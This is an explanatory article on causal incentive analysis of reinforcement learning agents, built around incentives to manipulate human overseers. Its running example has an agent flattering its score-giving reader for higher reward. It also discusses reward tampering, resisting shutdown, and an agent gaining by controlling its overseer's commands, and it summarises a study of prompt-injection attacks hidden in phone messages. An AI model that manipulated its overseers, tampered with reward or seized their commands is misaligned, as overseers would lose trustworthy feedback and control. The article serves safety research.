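# Causal incentive analysis of reinforcement learning agents: manipulation and human oversight

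## Incentives, causes and learning agents

Causal incentive analysis is a method for identifying what an artificial agent would gain by knowing about, responding to or controlling the things around it. The analyst draws the agent, its environment and its objective as a graph of causes and effects, then uses the arrows to identify the possible gains. Researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Toronto developed the method starting in 2019. Much of their work concerns agents that learn from reward and could increase that reward by influencing the people who supervise them.

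Suppose a company trains an agent to write reports, and a reader scores each one. The reader is the agent's overseer, meaning any person or system that rates, corrects, interrupts or shuts down an agent. The company wants good reports, but training rewards high scores. Scores rise when the reports improve, but also when the reader becomes easier to please. When does the agent benefit from changing the reader's judgement instead of doing the work? *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) puts a more general version of this problem at the core of worries about AI control: designers can rarely define success with perfect accuracy, so the objective they write down often rewards something they did not want. In the worst case, that includes ignoring or manipulating an instruction to shut down.

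### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns, largely by trial and error, to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

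Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop whose manager decides each day whether to buy new goods. The state is the stock level, either full or empty, and the action is the manager's decision. The reward is the day's profit, which depends on restocking when the shop is empty and not buying when it is full. Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, today's purchase, and random variation in customer demand and stocking errors. This kind of problem is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

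An action today can cost reward now and bring more later, so the agent needs a way to add rewards up over time. The usual sum is the return:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the shop manager's policy earns an expected 0.1 units of profit a day and γ is 0.9, the expected return is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

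This sum does not distinguish reward earned by good work from reward earned in other ways. In the report reader example, with invented numbers, honest work scores 7 out of 10 every round. The agent can instead spend one round on flattery, which scores 0 that round but makes the reader permanently one point more generous. At γ = 0.9, steady work returns 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, while flattery followed by work returns slightly more, 0 + 0.9 × 8/(1 − 0.9) = 72. At γ = 0.5, steady work returns 14 and flattery followed by work returns 8. The two strategies break even at γ = 0.875.

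So the answer depends on whether the agent can shift this reader's judgement, whether that judgement affects the reward, and whether later scores count for enough to make up for what the agent gives up now. The first condition depends on the reader and the other two on the objective. In this example, an agent that optimises only the current round's score has no reason to give up anything now for later scores, though it would still flatter the reader if flattery raised the score immediately.

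### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The calculation assumed that flattery changes the reader and that a changed reader gives different scores. These are causal claims, which a causal graph can represent. Each node is a variable, each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house alarm, which affects whether the security company calls. The graph has arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. It doesn't show how strong each influence is. A structural causal model adds this information by giving each variable a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random input representing everything the model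 leaves out.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. As Langlois and Everitt note in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), an intervention affects only what lies downstream, whereas observing a variable can also change one's beliefs about its causes. For example, pressing a burglar alarm's test button makes it more likely that someone will call about the alarm, but it doesn't make a burglary more likely.

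The difference can reverse a decision, as in a clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on B recover if it is below a slightly lower threshold, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because only old patients get it, while 37.5% of those on B do. But 40% would recover if everybody got A, against 30% if everybody got B, so the records make the worse treatment look better. An agent's choice of action works as an intervention, so a record in which contented readers and high scores go together cannot show whether doing something to the report reader would raise the score.

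A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. For example, if a driver brakes hard and avoids a crash, we can ask whether the braking prevented it. To answer this with a structural causal model, we keep the random inputs as they actually were (the wet road, the other car's speed), set the brake to "not pressed", and recompute the outcome. If ε stands for those inputs and Y for the outcome, Y(ε) is what happened and Yₓ(ε) is what would have happened with the variable X set to x.

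Nested counterfactuals can follow an effect along a single causal path. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which could affect test results both directly and through attendance. The nested question is how the students would do if the lecture were not put online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Similarly, we can isolate the part of the gain that comes from changing the report reader's judgement by asking what score today's report, word for word the same, would get from a reader whose judgement the flattery had already changed.

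According to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected in 1995 that interventions are not always clear, since it is hard to say what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex. Heckerman and Shachter proposed writing every possible intervention into the model as an explicit decision. Their objection is weaker for most variables in this field, such as a reward signal or a shutdown button, which somebody could physically set, than for a person's opinions or preferences, where several quite different interventions could go by the same name.

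The remaining tool, d-separation, tests whether learning the value of one variable can tell you anything about another, given what you already know. Influence runs only forward along arrows, but information can also run backward, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. The test therefore looks at every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks whether something blocks it. There are three patterns to check.

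- Chain (burglar → alarm → call). Knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Once you know that the alarm rang, the call adds nothing about burglars.
- Fork (forecast ← weather → grass). Knowing the middle variable again blocks the path. The forecast is informative about how green the lawn will be only while the weather itself is unknown.
- Collider (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). Here the path starts out blocked, and knowing the middle variable, or anything downstream of it, opens it. Burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

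If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated and therefore independent under any probabilities assigned to the graph. If a path is open, they are dependent under some choice of probabilities, but not necessarily all. The graph alone can therefore rule out dependence but cannot establish it. Likewise, the incentive tests built on these graphs can rule out an incentive but cannot show from the graph alone that one exists.

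A post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* gives the example of a Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The forecast can help him because an open path runs from it to the grass by way of the weather. The newspaper has no such path to the grass, so he loses nothing by ignoring the newspaper.

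### What an incentive is

In this literature, an incentive is a property of an objective and an environment together. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess player, human or machine, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. We can predict that the player will try to do so without knowing how it thinks, if we assume it is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. The environment matters as much as the goal. A pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, but a safe altitude for an aeroplane differs from one for a helicopter. Describing an agent's incentives therefore makes no claim about what goes on inside it, including any feelings or intentions.

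An objective can create incentives that nobody wrote into it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues consider a system that earns reward for correctly answering questions about the future. If a respected system of this kind predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the company to fail, which makes the answer correct. The system has an incentive to influence the world because its answers affect events and those events determine its reward.

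Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, changes the system's situation without changing the system itself. A coin toss decides whether people read its answer. On heads, they read it and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system therefore gains no reward by influencing events through its answer, because the reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it.

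Predictions of this sort assume an optimal agent, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede is almost always unrealistic. They defend the assumption by arguing that increasingly intelligent systems approach optimal behaviour. That seems reasonable, but it also assumes that training pushes the system towards the optimum of the objective in the diagram, and only experiments can show how far it does. Everitt, Fox and colleagues treat incentives as some of the forces on behaviour, alongside computational limits, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface between agent and environment. A half-trained agent may miss a manipulation that would benefit it, and an agent may also upset its overseer by accident, with nothing to gain.

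The analyst also has to know which causal graph to draw, and this may not be obvious. An agent acts on its beliefs about its environment, whether or not they are true. Langlois and Everitt therefore use their diagrams to represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure of the process that generates its data. Causal assumptions are still hard to avoid. Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without them.

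### From advising people to predicting machines

Influence diagrams predate the worry about learning agents. They come from decision analysis, which helps people and organisations choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, published a theory of the value of information in 1966, on what it is worth to learn something before deciding. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006) dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A conventional decision tree, with a branch for every scenario, would have been far too large. The diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. Howard and his colleague James Matheson set out the method in *Influence Diagrams* (1984), which the journal *Decision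 Analysis* reprinted in 2005. They presented the diagrams as descriptions that computers could process and people in all walks of life could understand.

Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, argues that influence diagrams had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning because they at first lacked a formal basis for tasks such as reading independence from the graph. Bayesian networks, which had that basis from the start, became central to the field instead. Pearl's later work on causality added interventions and counterfactuals.

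Meanwhile, AI safety researchers had produced many separate arguments about agents that tamper with their reward or resist being switched off. According to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, these arguments often relied on philosophical reasoning or on a mathematical model made for a single problem. Their 2019 paper combined the two older traditions in the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and utility, and proposed it as a common method. Two companion papers from DeepMind that year applied the diagrams to reward tampering and to proposed designs for safe advanced AI.

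Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help clients make better decisions, and earlier mathematical work looked for irrelevant observations mainly to find the best policy faster. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe their approach as an inversion of this. They treat the best policy as a prediction of what a trained system will do, and ask whether that behaviour is desirable. Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but polarising posts could shift the user's opinions and make their clicks easier to predict.

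The inversion suits machines better than people in one respect. The designers of a learning system chose its training objective and know what information it receives, whereas an outsider can rarely be sure what a university's admissions office is trying to achieve.

Ryan Carey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. FHI lists four early papers, covering formal tests for incentives, agents whose actions a user overrides, diagrams with several agents, and reward tampering. The group treats the first, *Agent Incentives*, as superseding both the 2019 paper on single decisions and the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues, some of whose terms it renamed. The group's later work covers deception, human control, and how to tell whether a system is an agent.

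## How a learning problem is drawn as a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues sort the nodes of a causal influence diagram into three kinds. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for the quantities it maximises. All other nodes are structure nodes, which some other papers, including *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), call chance nodes. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

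An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. Without that link, the agent cannot observe the variable directly, even if the outcome depends on it.

In one round of the report-writing example, the report is the decision node, the reader's judgement is a structure node and the score is the utility node. Arrows run from the report to the judgement, from the judgement to the score, and directly from the report to the score. If the agent works from a written brief, the brief is another structure node, with an information link to the report and an arrow to the score.

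### Filling in the numbers

The diagram has no numbers in it. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM, adds them. It has four parts, ⟨G, 𝓔, F, P⟩:

- G is the diagram, with a finite set of possible values for each node. The values of utility nodes are real numbers.
- 𝓔 contains one random input per node.
- F contains a function for every node except the decision.
- P gives the probabilities of the random inputs, which are independent of one another.

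The decision has no function because the agent must choose one. That function is the policy π, which may use a random input as well as the agent's observations. Adding π gives every node a function and produces an ordinary structural causal model, M_π = ⟨𝓔, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, where V is the set of all nodes. Interventions and counterfactuals therefore work as usual. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

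As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent can write a plain report or a flattering one, and the reader becomes either strict or generous. The reader's random input is a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. After a plain report, the reader is generous if the number is 1 or 2. After a flattering report, the reader is generous if it is 9 or less. A plain report scores 7, a flattering one scores 6, and a generous reader adds 2. The plain report has an expected score of 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.4 and the flattering one 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, so the optimal policy is to flatter.

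Suppose the company intervenes to make the reader strict whatever the report contains. The effect depends on when it intervenes. If the agent has already chosen flattery, the intervention applies to M_π and the score drops to 6. If the company intervenes before training, the agent faces a different model, in which the plain report is best and scores 7. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes interventions before and after the choice of policy in settings with several agents, but the distinction matters just as much with one.

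### Three steps of reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process of three steps has a state S, an action A and a reward R at each step. The actions are decisions and the rewards are utilities. The arrows follow a pattern:

- Sₜ → Aₜ is an information link, because the agent sees the current state.
- Sₜ → Rₜ and Aₜ → Rₜ mean that the reward depends on the state and the action.
- Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁ and Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ mean that both also affect the next state.

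The diagram has nine nodes and thirteen arrows. Total utility is the sum of the utility nodes, so discounting has to go inside them, with the second reward multiplied by γ and the third by γ². Every path from the first step to the third goes through S₂, which is how the Markov property appears in the graph.

This diagram does not include the overseer who reads the reports. The reward depends directly on the state and the action. An analyst who wants to study the overseer's role has to add the overseer to the diagram. The table illustrates one way to do this.

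| New node | What it stands for | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Bₜ | The reader's beliefs about the agent's work in round t | Last round's beliefs and last round's report |
| Fₜ | The reader's feedback, here a score | The state, the current report and the current beliefs |
| Θ | The reward function, here the rule in the company's software that converts scores into reward | None |

The reward Rₜ now has arrows only from Fₜ and Θ. The first report can raise the second reward along A₁ → S₂ → F₂ → R₂, for instance because research done in round one makes the next report better. It can also raise it along A₁ → B₂ → F₂ → R₂, by changing the reader's beliefs. The plain Markov decision process also included both effects, provided its state included everything about the reader, but it had no node for the reader's beliefs and so offered no way to analyze them separately.

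Missing arrows also represent assumptions. The diagram has no arrow into Θ because the analyst assumes that the agent cannot change the scoring software. If it can, the diagram needs Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ in place of Θ, with an arrow from each report to the next version of the rule. There is no arrow from B₂ to A₂ because the agent cannot directly observe the reader's state of mind. It may be able to guess that state from the last score, in which case the diagram needs an arrow from F₁ to A₂.

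### One action or the whole policy

The incentive tests in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper are for diagrams with a single decision, and the diagram above has three. The analyst can keep one action, say A₂, as the decision and assume fixed policies for A₁ and A₃, which turns those two actions into structure nodes. Alternatively, the analyst can add one decision node Π for the entire policy, chosen before the first step, with arrows to all three actions. Π and the current state then determine each action.

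In the diagram with A₂ as the decision, the agent cannot affect B₂, because the reader has already formed those beliefs. If Π is the decision instead, there is a path Π → A₁ → B₂ → F₂ → R₂, so a policy may well gain by shaping B₂. An analyst who looked only at the second action would correctly find no incentive to influence B₂ there. But training selects whole policies, and it can select one that flatters the reader in round one to get more reward in round two.

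An analyst can ask what the agent gains from seeing S₂ when it chooses A₂. The same question makes no sense for the policy Π, because S₂ is downstream of Π and a link from S₂ back to Π would create a loop. The analyst can still ask what the agent would gain from knowing the reader's initial beliefs before choosing a policy.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) draws a related distinction between the best rule and the best action. A rule can use only what the agent sees, while the best action is what someone who knew the whole starting situation would do, so sometimes no rule can reproduce it. For example, an agent that cannot tell whether a reader is already generous may do best by flattering every reader, even though flattering the generous ones is a waste.

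### Same probabilities, different incentives

A diagram must do more than give the right probabilities under every policy, as an appendix to Everitt and colleagues' paper shows. The appendix compares two diagrams with a decision D, a variable X and a utility U. In reality X affects U, but one diagram leaves out the arrow from X to U.

To put invented numbers on the example, let D be 1 if the agent flatters the reader and 0 if it doesn't. Let X be the reader's generosity, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Flattery can only raise it to 1, so X = D. Let U be the extra points on the report, with U = X. The true graph is D → X → U. The rival graph has arrows from D to X and from D to U, with X = D and U = D. In both graphs, D, X and U are always equal, whatever policy the agent follows, so no record of its behaviour could show which graph is true.

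Setting X to 2 from outside does distinguish the two graphs, because U rises to 2 in the true graph but still equals D in the rival graph. So only in the true graph would the agent gain from being able to set the reader's generosity, or benefit from flattery through its effect on the reader. Someone working from the rival graph would conclude that the agent has no interest in the reader's generosity.

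The appendix also has a pair of diagrams in which one arrow points the wrong way. Suppose an overseer's instruction determines the message on the agent's screen, and the agent acts on the message. If the analyst draws the arrow from message to instruction instead, the two still always match. But in the reversed diagram, changing the instruction doesn't change the message, so the agent appears not to respond to its overseer.

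Decision analysts had used a weaker standard. Heckerman and Shachter required, roughly, that whatever the decision affects must lie downstream of it, and all four diagrams in the appendix meet this requirement. The weaker standard is enough for Everitt and colleagues' results on the value of information, which, as they note, don't need causal arrows because they only concern what an observation reveals. Causal arrows are needed to analyze what an agent responds to or would like to control.

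### Where the arrows come from

Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is true of much of the report example, since the company wrote the software that turns scores into reward and knows which files the agent can read. But the company can't tell from the design whether flattery works on this particular reader.

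To draw an arrow like that one, the analyst needs only a rough judgement about what could affect what. Bareinboim and colleagues describe how to build a diagram from coarse, qualitative knowledge, and many different sets of functions fit the same diagram. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger assumption, because it excludes a direct influence that drawing the arrow would only allow. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow, although the analyst can then rule out less.

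Experiments can settle some of the doubtful cases. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, propose Interventional Boundary Discovery, a method for finding which observed variables an agent's actions can affect. They randomise the actions because records alone can mislead, as in the clinic example, and randomising cuts any link created by a hidden common cause. They record 80 runs of 200 steps under a simple pattern of actions and another 80 with every action chosen at random. For each variable, they measure the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and test whether the two sets of runs differ by more than chance would explain. If the sets do differ, the variable is downstream of the actions.

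Liu and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as walking and reaching, after adding between 6 and 100 irrelevant variables to the agent's observations. Across 12 settings, the selected variables had a mean F1 score of 0.95, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect. Agents trained on those variables matched agents trained on exactly the right ones in 11 of the 12 settings. On a reaching task with 50 irrelevant variables, the return was 929 with the selected variables, 925 with the right ones and 12 with all of them. One of the 11 matches means little because both kinds of agent scored about 6 on the hopping task, so neither had learned to hop.

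The most relevant test added a hidden cause that drove both the actions and 12 of the irrelevant variables. The F1 score of a standard method, which picks the variables most strongly associated with the actions, fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while the randomised method's score stayed at about 0.95.

This would be harder to do with a human overseer. The agent doesn't observe the overseer's beliefs, so someone would have to measure them, and people may object to an agent that treats them at random. The method also produces a list of variables the agent can influence rather than a full graph. An analyst could use it to show that the agent's reports change the overseer's beliefs, but would still have to establish that this change affects the reward.

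### Software, and agents that draw their own diagrams

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a Python library that checks a graph for incentives. The user enters the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. For a graph with a single decision, the library lists the nodes on which each kind of incentive is possible. If the user also supplies probabilities, it finds optimal policies and computes the effects of interventions.

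In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, a university's model predicts whether an applicant is strong or weak. The application is equally likely to be good or poor, and the model earns one point if its prediction matches the application. The *PyCID* library returns the obvious rule, predicting whatever the application indicates, with an expected utility of 1. The library can check what follows from a graph, but it cannot test whether the graph is right. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page describes a later version, 0.8, but as of August 2025 the software index ecosyste.ms showed no change to the code since September 2023.

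Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw the graph themselves. Before starting a task, the model uses PyCID functions to build a diagram of its own decision, with utility nodes for both helpfulness and safety. A checking function catches loops and disconnected pieces. The diagram then goes into the model's prompt as text, and the model can revise it after each step. In one task, a user asks a phone agent to follow the suggestion in a text message from Brian. The first diagram contains nothing alarming, but the messages turn out to contain plans for a theft. After reading them, the model adds the risk to its diagram and refuses.

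Hahm and colleagues used three sets of tests: MobileSafetyBench, which has phone tasks; RedCode-Exec, which has 4,050 cases of harmful code; and AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful requests and 176 harmless counterparts. With GPT-4o, the diagrams raised the refusal rate by 54, 16 and 13 percentage points respectively over prompts that only told the model to be careful. The next table shows how much of this increase came from revising the diagram along the way.

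| Harmful tasks refused | Diagram revised | Diagram left alone |
|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| RedCode-Exec | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| AgentHarm | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Revision helped a lot on the phone tasks, where the danger often appears only partway through. It hardly helped on tasks where the danger is in the request from the start. With diagrams, GPT-4o still successfully ran the harmful code in 41.8% of the RedCode-Exec cases, down from 54.2% with the safety prompt. Each action cost about three times as much. Some models also completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages.

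Ten further phone tasks had an attacker's instructions hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted the attack in seven tasks with a diagram and in one without. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted in only one with a diagram, and Qwen2.5-72B resisted in three either way. Hahm and colleagues saw both weaker models add wrong nodes to their diagrams in response to the attacker's text.

All four models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The tests measure refusals and completed tasks, not the accuracy of the diagrams. Listing possible consequences may make a model more careful even if it gets some of the arrows wrong. The results are decent evidence for diagrams as a prompting technique, but little reason to trust a model's diagram as an analysis of that model's own incentives.

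### Joining rounds together

In Benthall and Lujan's structural causal decision process, the analyst draws one round instead of every round and specifies which variables at its end become the starting variables of the next. One variable in the round serves as the discount factor, which can therefore change over time. The model of a single round is close to a SCIM, but it can also limit which actions the agent may take and include starting variables with no function or probabilities of their own. Another model can attach at these open variables, and the variables that the two models share form a bridge.

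Their simplest example is a consumer who spends some money this year and saves the rest for next year. Savings are the only link the diagram needs between the two years. If high spending this year also creates habits that make next year's spending less satisfying, the links must include this year's spending too. Similarly, if flattering the report reader in one round affects scores in the next, the links between rounds must include the reader's beliefs as well as the state of the work.

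A good bridge also saves computation. Suppose the bridge variables add no information about later utility once we know the later decisions and what the agent saw when making them. We can then solve the last round for each value of the bridge and work backwards. With 1,000 possible policies in each of two rounds and a bridge with 10 values, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

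Analysts usually solve the standard model of a partly hidden environment, the partially observable Markov decision process, by assuming that the agent combines everything it has seen into up-to-date beliefs. Benthall and Lujan's diagrams instead treat memory as another variable, so an agent can have none, or can give up something else to get more. So far, Benthall and Lujan have provided worked examples with a single agent but no experiments, and they are still developing their software library, scikit-agent.

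### Badly chosen variables and changing relations

Whether one variable directly causes another depends on which other variables are in the diagram. Under Carey, Fox and Everitt's definition, A directly causes B if changing A can still change B when all the other variables in the chosen set are held fixed. If the analyst leaves out the reader's beliefs, the path from report to beliefs to score becomes a single arrow from report to score. The smaller diagram is still correct, but the analyst can't use it to ask whether the agent gains by changing those beliefs.

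A node can also be too broad. A node for "the reader's beliefs" covers both the belief that a report is accurate, which a good report should change, and a general fondness for the agent, which it should not. Splitting the node fixes this, but only if someone thinks of the distinction beforehand.

Leaving out a whole channel of influence is worse. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a model by Schumacher and Thysen in which an employee overlooks the effect of cold calling on reputation. She therefore overestimates how well cold calling pays, and her employer can exploit the mistake. An analyst who overlooks a channel from the agent to its overseer makes the same kind of error, and the tests will rule out an incentive that exists. I think this is the most serious of the objections, because these graphs are mainly useful for ruling incentives out.

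*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that the diagrams describe one agent in an otherwise random environment. Its example adds a second mouse to the problem of a mouse looking for cheese, so that each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The objection applies to overseers, who have their own aims and may change how they score once they suspect flattery. Some diagrams can represent several agents, but drawing the reader as a structure node assumes that the reader responds in a fixed way.

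Everitt and colleagues say that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. Suppose an agent gains access to the scoring software in round 50. The analyst can make that access a variable and draw the arrow from reports to the reward function in advance. This works for changes that somebody foresaw, but the diagram must then include every arrow that might be needed, and each extra arrow can reduce the number of incentives that the analyst can rule out from the graph alone. Repeating a one-round diagram doesn't help, because it repeats the same arrows, and Liu and colleagues assume in their experiments that the causal structure stays fixed while they probe it. If an agent finds a new way to influence its overseer after deployment, someone has to notice and redraw the graph.

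## Four tests for what an agent gains by knowing or controlling

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues list four things a causal model can reveal about an agent: what it wants to know, what it wants to control, how it will respond to commands and how it will influence its environment. These correspond roughly to four formal tests: value of information, value of control, the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive.

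Each test has a definition and a graphical criterion. The definition applies to a full model, with functions and probabilities specified, and determines whether that model has the incentive. The criterion uses only the graph's arrows. Carey calls a criterion sound if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every model with that graph. A complete criterion rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone. If a complete criterion does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, and the graph "admits" the incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision.

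### Value of information

Suppose an overseer gives a robot one of two commands, stop or go, with equal probability. The robot earns a reward of 1 for obeying and 0 otherwise. If it sees the command before acting, it can always earn 1, but if it doesn't, every policy earns 0.5 on average. The command's value of information is the difference, 0.5. Carey gets the same figures for a player who guesses how a coin landed.

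Write V for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, V = max_π E_π[U]. Then, for a variable X and a decision D:

VoI(X) = V(with the link X → D) − V(without it)

An observation the agent already has is "material" if losing it would lower V. X can't be downstream of the decision, because adding a link from X to the decision would then create a loop.

The criterion uses d-separation. Add the link X → D if it is missing. Then treat the decision and everything the agent observes, apart from X, as known. X is nonrequisite if no open path connects it to any utility node downstream of the decision:

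X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Pa_D is the set of observations, and U_D is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. If a variable is nonrequisite in a graph, it has no value of information in any model with that graph. Every other variable is requisite, and the graph admits value of information for it. The decision counts as known because the path X → D → U carries only the agent's own reaction to X. If that is the only path, the agent can pick the best action without observing X.

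Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations produces the minimal reduction of the graph. In the example of Mr Jones and his lawn, the minimal reduction keeps the link from the weather forecast and drops the one from the newspaper. Two of the other criteria also use the minimal reduction.

The soundness proof uses a lemma that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations. Any optimal policy can be turned into one by replacing the real value of each nonrequisite observation with a fixed possible value. For example, Mr Jones would act every morning as if the newspaper had arrived. His expected utility stays the same because, given the other observations, the nonrequisite ones carry no information about any utility he can affect.

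Observations that can each be deleted safely on their own may not be safe to delete together. If two weather apps show the same forecast, someone who has one gains nothing from the other, but deleting both could leave them worse off. The graphical test rules this problem out. If an open path ran from the utility to a group of deleted observations, the stretch up to the first member it meets would still be open if we knew all the other members, so the test would have classed that member as requisite and kept it.

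Completeness is harder to prove, because an open path guarantees only that X and the utility are dependent under some probabilities, and that dependence may not help the agent decide. If the robot gets a bonus on sunny days whatever it does, knowing the weather helps it predict its reward but not choose an action. A proof therefore has to construct a model in which knowing X improves the decision. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but according to Everitt and colleagues, their argument established only dependence. Nielsen and Jensen's criterion also treated X itself as known, so taken literally it would miss observations that matter. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved completeness in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim independently.

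### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable if, on some occasion, setting that variable to a different value from outside would change the decision. In symbols, there is some value x and some setting ε of the random inputs for which:

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. For the robot that sees its command, the only optimal policy is to obey. Switching the command from stop to go changes what the robot does, so the command has a response incentive. The colour of the overseer's shirt doesn't have one, because some optimal policies ignore it. Another optimal policy might respond to the shirt, for instance by moving left on blue days when left and right are equally good.

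An agent can have a response incentive on a variable it doesn't observe directly. Suppose the command reaches the robot as a message on a screen. Changing the command changes the message and therefore the action, so there is a response incentive on the command. If the screen is always accurate, seeing the command as well adds nothing, and its value of information is zero. If the screen breaks, seeing the command would again be worth 0.5, but there is no response incentive because the robot has no way of responding to the command.

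A graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, meaning that X is a requisite observation or upstream of one. This graphical criterion is sound because some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If X is neither one of these observations nor upstream of one, setting X to another value can't change the decision under that policy. One optimal policy that doesn't respond to X is enough to rule out the incentive.

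To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues build a model on any graph that meets the criterion. In the simplest case, a fair coin S equals 1 or −1, and the agent sees W = X × S, where X is normally 1. Its utility is S × D, where D is its decision, so it can get a utility of 1 every time by copying W. Setting X to 0 makes W equal 0, so the agent learns nothing about S and its average utility drops to 0 under any policy. The change in X must therefore alter some of the agent's decisions under every optimal policy.

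In some graphs, the observation is connected to the utility less directly, through colliders. Suppose the agent has to match a second coin T, which it can't see. It still sees W, along with O = S × T, which shows only whether the two coins match. Neither observation helps alone, since T is still equally likely to be 1 or −1 given either one. Multiplying them gives W × O = S² × T = T. Longer chains need one more multiplication for each additional collider. The same construction completes the proof for value of information, because hiding an observation that every optimal policy must respond to lowers the attainable utility.

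Everitt and colleagues also apply response incentives to fairness. In their hypothetical example, a university trains a model to predict new students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attended, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their grades. Gender affects none of these. The prediction is counterfactually unfair to an attribute if changing that attribute would change the prediction. This is possible for both race and gender, since both are upstream of the prediction. But the link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, so only race can have a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair to an attribute if and only if it has a response incentive.

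The university could remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the model. The graph then admits value of information for race, because race provides evidence about the student's education that the model no longer gets from the school. If another input correlated with race, the model might start using that input.

A response incentive is often desirable for human oversight. For example, a system should have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. But a robot rewarded for doing the opposite of each command would also have a response incentive on the command. The test can show that an instruction affects the agent's choice, but the analyst has to check separately whether the agent obeys it.

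### Value of control

Now suppose the robot could decide how the command comes about. The value of control of X is the gain from replacing the function that determines X with the best available function g, which can use only the same causes and random input as the original:

VoC(X) = max_{π,g} E_π[U_g] − max_π E_π[U]

U_g is the utility under the new function. If the robot can't see the command, controlling it is worth 0.5, because the robot can fix the command at "go" and always go. If the robot can see the command, it already earns 1, so control is worth nothing. In this example, a working screen would therefore remove the benefit of taking over the overseer's commands.

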